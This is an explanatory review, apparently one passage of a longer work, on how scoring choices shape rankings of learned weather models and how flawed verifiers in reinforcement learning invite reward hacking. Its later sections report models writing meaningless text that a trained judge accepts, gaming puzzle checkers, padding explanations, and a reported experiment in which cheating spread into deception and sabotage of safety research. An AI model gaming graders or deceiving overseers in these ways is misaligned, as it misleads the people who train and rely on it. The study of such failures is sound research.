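The learned model scores better when all days are counted but worse when only record days are, even though both models use the same information. Scoring only the record days leaves out the ten false alarms. Such a score rewards forecasting extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

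Averaging alone does not produce this reversal. If the physics-based model forecast 40°C on a random half of the uncertain days, its mean squared error on record days would be 50, twice the learned model's. It does better on record days only if it tends to forecast hotter than the average on those days. Wessel and colleagues found this tendency in HRES, which was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. This could mean that HRES forecasts heat too readily, or that its forecasts contain information that the ensemble average loses.

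Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran other tests. In one, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down and measured how many records it caught and how many of its record forecasts came true. In the example, adding 5 degrees to every learned forecast would flag the same 20 days as the physics-based run, so this test should reduce the disadvantage of averaging. HRES still did better on heat, cold and wind. This result is the best evidence that its advantage was partly real, although the main version of the test checked HRES against ECMWF's own analysis and the learned models against ERA5.

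### Comparing probabilities with probabilities

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles. If 10 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed a record, the ensemble gives a 20% probability that the record will fall. The Brier score is the average squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In the example, both single forecasts score 0.10, the physics-based run because of ten false alarms and the learned average because of ten missed records. A forecast that gives a 50% chance of a record on each uncertain day scores 0.05.

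Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison covered forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, because weather services routinely correct the raw output before publishing it. The correction adjusted the average and spread at each location, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

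| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records above every member | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The raw physics-based ensemble was too confident. Nearly 50% more records occurred than its probabilities implied, and about four in ten records were hotter than all of its forecasts. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than every physics-based ensemble member had forecast 12 and 36 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

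The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned ones, but partly because it forecast too many, and its Brier score was still worse than theirs. By the figures in the table, WeatherNext 2 improved on the corrected ensemble by about 12% and WeatherGen by about 8%. Those margins are roughly half and two-fifths, respectively, of their advantages over the raw ensemble. A simple correction therefore removes much of the gap, and the more elaborate corrections that weather services use might remove more.

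Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they train on the same historical data, but that prediction was wrong for record heat in 2022.

### The choice of reference data

The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts mainly against ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When checked against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for three-day forecasts of records at midnight Greenwich time.

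ERA5 and the operational analysis both come partly from a physics-based model, and learned models pick up the biases of whichever dataset they train on. An older learned model trained only on ERA5 did worst when scored against the operational analysis for 2020 but clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check, though both datasets also use station data. For station records, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, while WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. Every ensemble missed more records at the stations: 50–52% of them exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, and 62–63% exceeded every member of the physics-based one. The station results support the ranking, but they suggest that the miss rates in the table are too optimistic for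 people who need a forecast for one place.

### Misses against false alarms

Zhang also worked with Biegert and colleagues (2026) on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which tests how far the choice of score affects the ranking. They took forecasts for 2022 from HRES and three learned models that each make a single forecast, and scored the same forecasts in several ways. The table shows how the models did on heat records.

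| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally scored best when the score covered only observed records, as in the original study. At longer lead times, it did worse than all the learned models on a version of squared error that also counts false alarms. This second score penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, so it is not neutral either. Biegert and colleagues also separated how much information each forecast contained from how well the model had adjusted its numbers. The forecasts contained roughly equal information, except for Pangu-Weather's, which contained less. Most of the difference in scores came from the adjustment.

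HRES predicted heat records too often, as in the made-up example. But it predicted about the right number of cold and wind records and missed fewer of them than any learned model. Predicting too many extremes therefore cannot fully explain its advantage on the score that covers only observed records.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, converted each single forecast into a set of probabilities before scoring it, using the relationship between that model's past forecasts and the observed weather. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings in 2020, one of the years in which Zhang and colleagues had found HRES better at forecasting records. However, the conversion used the same data as the test, so the scores measure how informative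 each model's forecasts could be with ideal corrections, not how well the uncorrected forecasts would have worked.

The right score depends on what people do with the forecast. In the example with 100 days, suppose each warning costs a city one unit and each record without a warning costs *L* units. Following the physics-based run costs 20 units, for 20 warnings. Following the learned average costs 10*L*, because it never gives a warning. The physics-based run is therefore better for a city if *L* is more than 2, and the learned average is better if *L* is less. A forecast of a 50% chance lets each city choose the cheaper policy. All of these scores are easy to compute, but none is a clear error criterion for every user.

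### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

A model can be better at one part of a tropical cyclone forecast and worse at another. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For 2025, they compared the two Google ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the 41 storms that each ensemble tracked well enough to score. For about 90% of these storms, WeatherNext 2 (FGN in the paper) gave more probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did. WeatherGen did so for 78%.

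Both learned ensembles tended to underestimate the strongest winds, especially in the first part of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to ECMWF's analysis. This may be partly because the learned ensembles were trained on ERA5, which itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Their wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after their developers fine-tuned them on the newer analysis. If so, a clear score will not fix the problem, because training rewards the model for reproducing winds that are too weak.

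The test also included only storms that formed, so it could not count forecasts of storms that never appeared. The ranking does not hold on every benchmark. Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench, in which NOAA's physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the learned ensembles tested.

### Training without strong cyclones

Researchers can test extrapolation directly by removing extreme events from the training data and checking whether the model can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train, and measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

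They made five versions of the ERA5 training data for 1979 to 2015:

- all of the data
- no samples with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5
- the same amount of data removed at random, but with the strong storms kept
- no strong storms in the western Pacific
- no strong storms in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in total, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

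Networks trained on strong storms forecast the test storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Removing other data at random made little difference. When the training data included no strong tropical storms, the forecast storms stopped strengthening soon after they reached the limit of that data. Their pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while a Category 5 storm in this data is below 970. When a forecast started from a storm already beyond the limit, the networks predicted that it would weaken.

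Wessel and colleagues' objection about averages does not explain this failure, because all the networks had the same design and score and differed only in their training data. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either, because the networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. A forecaster using them would have had no sign that a forecast of a moderate storm was wrong.

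Networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did better. They could forecast some Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in the other ocean. Strong storms outside the tropics have equally low pressures, but training on them did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

This may explain why learned ensembles can forecast record heat but FourCastNet could not forecast unfamiliar cyclones. A temperature that is a record for London in July can be common in Madrid, so a network's training data may include many similar situations from elsewhere. Removing the strong storms from FourCastNet's training data left nothing similar anywhere in the tropics. A local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than Zhang and colleagues assumed.

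The experiment tested one early model on one kind of weather, without a physics-based model for comparison. Sun and colleagues expect newer learned models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but nobody has repeated the experiment on the Google ensembles.

### Weak opponents in fluid simulation

The weather studies at least compared learned models with a leading physics-based system, whereas other research on fluids often uses a much weaker baseline. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 articles they found that compared the two, 76 claimed that machine learning did better.

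McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. First, both methods must have either equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run much faster on a coarser grid, so comparing a rough learned solver with a very precise standard one gives little evidence of which is better. Second, the standard method must be efficient for the problem.

Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 made a fair comparison. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles, using a stronger standard method. In nine cases the stronger method was at least 100 times as fast as the original baseline, and in seven it outperformed the learned solver.

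Most of the ten articles were highly cited and dealt with simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The review also relied on two specialists to judge which methods are efficient, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. It excluded one popular family of learned solvers because standard methods were already known to beat them at this job, which if anything makes the field look better than it is.

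Researchers also measure different things in fluid simulation and weather forecasting. Learned fluid solvers approximate the solution of known equations, and their main possible advantage is speed. A learned weather model can be more accurate than a physics-based one because it can correct for the approximations in the physics. But the choice of baseline matters in weather forecasting too, as the results for the corrected ensemble show.

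### What one year of forecasts leaves open

Wessel and colleagues' main results cover one year and one variable, temperature. Temperature changes smoothly from place to place, which makes it easier to forecast and to check than heavy rain or the peak wind in a storm. Their study did not test cold or wind records, and Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5 is unreliable for it. The physics-based ensemble has also improved since 2022, when it used a coarser grid.

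The hundreds of thousands of heat records in 2022 also came from far fewer independent weather events. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells on several days, and each record counts separately, so a few large events can decide the result for a whole region. In Australia, WeatherGen had almost no advantage over the physics-based ensemble on records, and one year is too short to tell whether the cause was a weakness of the model or the particular weather of 2022.

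## Rules and trained models as graders in AI training

In the weather studies, the choice of score changed how people ranked finished models. A score used in training has a larger effect, because training changes the model to raise its score. If the score has a flaw, training can produce a model that exploits the flaw to score well without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

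### Training on checked answers

Developers teach language models mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It relies on a verifier, a component that decides whether an output is correct. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of a common version:

1. The model writes several separate answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not.
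3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each rejected one about −0.6. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

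Engineers can write the verifier by hand as a set of rules or use a trained model. For mathematics, a rule-based verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For code, it runs the program on tests. A trained verifier is usually a language model that reads the answer alongside the key and judges whether the answer is correct.

### Correct answers that rules reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rules and trained models as verifiers of mathematical answers. They collected 8,000 answers that four language models gave to problems from four training collections, and used a larger model, GPT-4o, to label each answer right or wrong. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some for science questions, and agreed with GPT-4o almost every time.

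Three widely used rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more, so nearly every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower, averaging 86% for the simplest checker and 92% and 93% for the other two. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the answer key had π/4.

Recall fell as the models became stronger, apparently because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. On general science questions, the three checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

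Better rules can recover some of these answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers. The worst configuration accepted 54% and the best 95%.

### Adding a trained judge

Huang and colleagues then built hybrids, in which a trained model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. They used these hybrids to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and tried three models for the second check. One was an off-the-shelf model that had not been trained to check answers, another was a public verifier called general-verifier, and the third was a verifier that they fine-tuned from the off-the-shelf model. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's test scores after training. The mathematics scores are averages over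 six benchmarks at the best point of each run.

| Verifier used in training | Mathematics, DeepscaleR problems | Mathematics, Skywork problems | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then off-the-shelf model | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then Huang and colleagues' verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

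The off-the-shelf judge added 2.3 points and increased training time by about 26%. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 rounds of training with the fine-tuned judge on the DeepscaleR problems, the rewards suddenly rose while GPT-4o's grades for the same answers fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to write text with no mathematical content, which the fine-tuned judge accepted.

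The rules rejected this text, but the hybrid passes every rejection to the trained judge, which accepted it. A hybrid of this kind accepts whatever either part accepts, including all of the judge's false positives. Requiring both parts to accept would have blocked the exploit but lost the extra recall that was the reason for adding the judge.

Fine-tuning does not always have this result, since general-verifier is also fine-tuned and its runs showed no sign of hacking.

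### Verifiers that explain and verifiers that only decide

Most of these verifiers are generative, which means they write out reasoning before giving a verdict, while discriminative verifiers give the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds on 13 types of non-answer, such as meaningless text, attached to 471 problems. The most successful type was accepted by one generative verifier 78% of the time. On six representative types, two discriminative verifiers from the xVerify family accepted at most about 1% of the non-answers.

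Larger generative models were usually harder to fool, but a mathematics model with 72 billion parameters still accepted 12% of the non-answers on average, compared with 1.2% for a general-purpose model of the same size.

When Huang and colleagues trained a model with the larger xVerify verifier as the second judge, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. They suggest that a discriminative verifier is more robust because it writes no reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. This is plausible, but the verifiers also differed in their training data and underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing out reasoning.

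The off-the-shelf judge was not robust, even though the model trained against it did not exploit it. It accepted 24% of one type of non-answer that its fine-tuned version had wrongly accepted. Huang and colleagues think the model in training was too weak to discover this flaw. A stronger model might discover it, so a training run without exploitation is evidence only about that verifier paired with that model.

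### How errors change the learning signal

A simple noise model describes what verifier errors do to training. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and *m* the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *m*, and a wrong one earns *f*. Training can only tell them apart by the difference,

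*J* = 1 − *f* − *m*

A perfect verifier has *J* = 1, and a random one has *J* = 0. If *J* is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones.

Rad and colleagues worked out how the share of wrong answers, *p*, changes during training. In the simplest case,

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the step size and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. They tested this by training a small model on Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of a set of tests. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

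| *f* | *m* | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order matches the prediction, and the model nearly stopped solving problems once *J* was slightly negative. The theory also predicts that any positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy, only more slowly. The experiment could not confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

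Engineers who know a verifier's false-positive rate *f* and false-negative rate *m* can correct for its errors by replacing each reward *r* with (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *m*). Correct answers then get an average reward of 1, and wrong answers an average of 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a correction of this kind, and another that needs only the false-negative rate, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both improved training, but they assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted and every correct answer equally likely to be rejected.

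### When the better verifier becomes the worse one

An invented example shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose a rule-based verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of correct ones, so *J* = 0.85. A learned verifier accepts 4% of wrong answers and rejects 6% of correct ones, so *J* = 0.90 and it looks better on a fixed test set.

Suppose the learned verifier always accepts one kind of worthless output that the rules always reject. The model almost never writes this kind of output before training, so the test set contains no examples. As the model writes it more often during training, the learned verifier's false-positive rate rises.

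| Share of wrong answers that are of this kind | Learned verifier's *f* | Learned verifier's *J* | Rules' *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.90 | about 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.80 | about 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.42 | about 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −0.06 | about 0.85 |

The rules do better than the learned verifier once about 5% of wrong answers are of this kind, and the verifier's signal turns negative at about 94%. The verifier still scores 0.90 on the old test set.

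The worthless output was the highest-scoring behaviour even before training began, because it earns a reward of 1 every time, while a correct answer earns 0.94 on average. *J* describes the average answer that the model writes now, but training searches for the answers that score highest. It can find the worthless output only if the model writes it at least once.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

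Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building specific errors into a perfect verifier. They trained small language models on sums with decimals. With the perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Random verifier errors mostly slowed learning, as the noise model predicts. Rejecting every correct answer written in English also mostly slowed learning, even though the verifier then rejected almost every answer at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and largely caught up.

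Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were only roughly right, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about step 50 of training, and accuracy stalled. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

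Gupta and Joshi also report training a model with a rule that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the rule required one word, the model added it to otherwise sensible reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64%. When it required another word, associated with programming, the model wrote imitation code with an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The outcome depended on how often the model used the word before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be right.

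Gupta and Joshi find that, across the studies they reviewed, errors that a model can learn to trigger cause stalls or collapses, while random errors mostly delay learning. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Qwen models can behave oddly. In one study, purely random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by 21 points, although the noise model predicts no gain. Researchers still disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the test problems.

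### Hand-written checks have exploits too

Trained judges tend to accept too much and answer-matching rules tend to reject too much, but this depends on what the rules check. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model has to find a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The hand-written verifier checks only whether the answer sorts the given examples correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the right label for each example instead of giving a general rule. Older models without this training did not do this. According to Gupta and Joshi, a stricter verifier that also tests the answer on an equivalent version of the puzzle nearly eliminated the problem in training.

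*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage more precisely. Its task uses access policies, which are sets of rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The model has to explain a decision by citing those features, and its true score falls if it omits any or adds irrelevant ones.

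In one experiment, a model with four billion parameters was trained against several deliberately weakened verifiers. The exact verifier was used to track the model's true score, which was 0.73 before training.

| What the verifier checked | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Everything, exactly | 0.84–0.91 |
| Everything, but with one policy rule missing | 0.84–0.88 |
| The cited features, as read by a language model | 0.87 |
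| Only whether the decision was right | 0.71 |
| Only whether the relevant features were cited | 0.69 |
| Everything, with 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.65–0.68 |
| Only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.64–0.67 |

The last verifier in the table is a precise, hand-written check, but it does not penalise extra features. Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites those three plus five others. The verifier gives the explanation full marks because the cited features still determine the decision, but the true score before any other penalties is only about 0.55. When a model cannot reliably identify which features matter, citing more of them can therefore raise its verifier score but never lower it. In one run, this verifier's average score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.

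The learned judge did no measurable harm, although Arunkumar and colleagues trained against it only once. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because every answer soon had the right decision. All the rewards in a group were then the same, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps.

In ten further runs with different software and models, the check on whether the features settled the decision always did some damage, but much less than in the original runs. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The experiment shows that a hand-written check can do this kind of damage, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

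A grader that combines rules with a trained model can still be exploited. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned to write output that overwhelmed the language-model part of such a grader. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

### Reward hacking beyond the training tasks

Reward hacking also appears in released models, at very different rates. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that when the security company Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. That is too few scenarios to show much about how often this happens in ordinary use.

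Experiments at Anthropic have had different results on how far cheating spreads to other behaviour. In one from 2025, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling it during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the deception and sabotage.

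For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks it could find. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on other graded tasks. Elsewhere it was no worse than the ordinary version, except when a prompt said its behaviour would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The two models learned to cheat in different ways, which may explain the different results.

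### Is checking easier than producing?

The use of verifiers rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes this case with examples like sudoku. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that such examples are selectively chosen. NP, which computer scientists often cite as support, is by definition the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so it is no evidence about problems outside that class.

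The essay's counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

A checker doesn't have to handle every program. It can reject any program it can't analyze, or require a proof along with the answer, as the proof checker Lean does. It will then reject some correct programs, but the training experiments suggest that these false negatives are usually less harmful than false positives.

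The reply works only if the checker can tell when it can't follow an output, and a judge that accepts meaningless text can't. Checking also gets harder as the claim gets broader. An expert can usually confirm a security hole in a program once somebody points it out, but confirming that there are no holes means considering every way to attack the program. A verifier used to train a model has the harder job. It has to be right about every output the model might write, because the model only has to come across one wrong output that passes.

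Studies of language models give limited support to the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that verification is usually easier for them than generation, but that listing all the acceptable answers to a question is a kind of generation. People who write answer keys and tests face the same difficulty. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions. This makes sense because checking a date from memory requires knowing the date, whereas a sudoku solution can be checked against the rules of the puzzle.

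Checking one ordinary answer is often easier than producing it. But building a checker that stays accurate while a model trains against it may be harder than solving the original problem.

### Accuracy on a sample and resistance to training

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three separate requirements for a verifier: it must be accurate, take much less work than producing an answer, and stay accurate when a model trains to get past it. The paper credits proof checkers, game rules and program execution with all three, but program execution doesn't meet all three when the tests are incomplete. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. For 28.5% of those tasks, an automated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

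Accuracy on a fixed sample still helps rule out bad verifiers. In one study in the same review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But among reasonably accurate verifiers, accuracy is much less predictive of how well the trained model will do. One trained verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed sample, yet it improved the results of the model trained with it by only 0.8 points.

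Graders therefore need separate tests of how well they resist optimisation pressure. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking a verifier with deliberately awkward outputs before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each weakened verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and this helped to predict which verifiers would cause harm. The verifier that ignored extra features preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. However, their test explanations included padded ones. Such a test can find only the weaknesses that somebody thought to include, and training may expose others.

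The average reward can rise during training while the share of correct answers falls. Suppose a verifier never rejects a correct answer. At first it accepts 60% of a model's answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 90% and half of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.9, but only 45% of answers are now correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect such a decline, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer had been correct. Detecting it requires some information about correctness from outside the verifier.

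Moya and colleagues get that information from audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In their experiments, training on the audit results as well as the rewards reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers. The amount of outside checking needed can vary widely. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to get the stalled models learning again, but the collapsing models needed it on every second step.

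## Measurable and hard-to-judge work in AI safety

A model in training can exploit even a precise hand-written check, and much of AI safety research has no check. Researchers have no answer key that shows whether a model is honest or whether a research project will be worth doing. AI companies have begun to give some of this research to AI anyway, so they need to know which parts AI does well and when people can rely on the results.

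### Should safety be a learning problem?

Safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about an early version of this question on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Yudkowsky had listed problems that a safe AI would have to avoid, such as unwanted side effects, and expected that people would need to solve them directly. Christiano wanted to turn almost all of them into learning problems. In his approach, an AI told to paint all the cars pink treats the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the AI can learn from such judgements without anyone writing down what counts as a side effect.

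Christiano pointed out that hand-coding has a poor record compared with learning. Posing a vague philosophical issue as a learning problem also makes it precise, because success then means something like a higher reward in a training environment. Researchers will have more powerful learning systems later, so people working now should concentrate on problems that learning cannot solve. Christiano thought that researchers could find out which problems those are only through experience.

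Yudkowsky (2016) doubted that the experience would come in time. If simple systems behaved badly, Christiano could reply that more capable ones would do better, and the world might end before anyone found out. If simple systems behaved well, that might be because the test problems were just like the training problems. In that case, Yudkowsky wrote, "you're not testing the mission-critical part of the assumption". He also thought it dangerous to depend on a system that nobody understands even in the abstract, but did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

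Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be right, because Christiano's point about the track record concerns performance and Yudkowsky's worry is about evidence for trust. The cyclone experiment in the section on weather is a small example of Yudkowsky's worry, because networks trained without strong storms passed the ordinary tests and then failed on strong storms. The experiment also shows that researchers can test the critical part of the assumption by leaving the difficult cases out of training, if they know which cases those are.

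### Search and design

Alex Flint, another safety researcher, developed the point about understanding in a 2020 essay, "Search versus design". Machine learning is a form of search, because it looks for whatever scores well on a test. In design, people build something from parts and develop a story about why it works. The story of a database, for example, is that it holds tables made of rows, and people who rely on that story are rarely surprised. Flint asked whether anyone would use a neural network that had sorted numbers flawlessly in many tests if one wrong output could kill someone. An engineer can read the code of an ordinary sorting program and see that it sorts every list correctly.

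A critic replied that nobody should build a system in which a single sorting error kills someone, which is close to Littlewood and Strigini's advice about aircraft software. Flint agreed but argued that advanced AI would still need some properties that never fail, and that testing from the outside cannot show that a system has them. He also accepted that plenty of hand-written software is a mess that nobody understands, so designing a system by hand makes an accurate explanation of how it works possible but doesn't guarantee one.

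Flint hoped to automate design, so that AI would produce both an artifact and an explanation of how it works. Simply searching for a good pair would not work, because a search cannot distinguish a true explanation from a merely convincing one. The same problem arises when AI agents do safety research and write up their own methods.

### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received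 a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each of three to five benchmarks was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores). This favors broad improvement, since a method that closes 20% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 20% overall, while one that closes 60% on two and nothing on the third scores zero. The best methods' overall scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting a flawed measure of success.

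Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favoured the agents. The humans each submitted an idea without seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and choosing the best also favours lucky attempts. The geometric mean especially penalises a single attempt, because failing to improve one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison. A better test of what human judgement adds compared 30 further runs,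 each started from a human idea, with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The runs started from human ideas did no better.

The improvements carried over to some new tests. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Methods chosen for further testing also did better in almost all cases under Petri, an automated audit that uses longer conversations. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The result did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark.

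Each of these tests measured the failure that the agents had tried to fix. The results are good evidence that a method reduced deception, for example, but not that it made the model safer in ways nobody measured. Chen and colleagues checked for lost ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something different. This requirement is a modest version of Flint's automated design. The paper accurately describes how the agent trained the model, but doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does.

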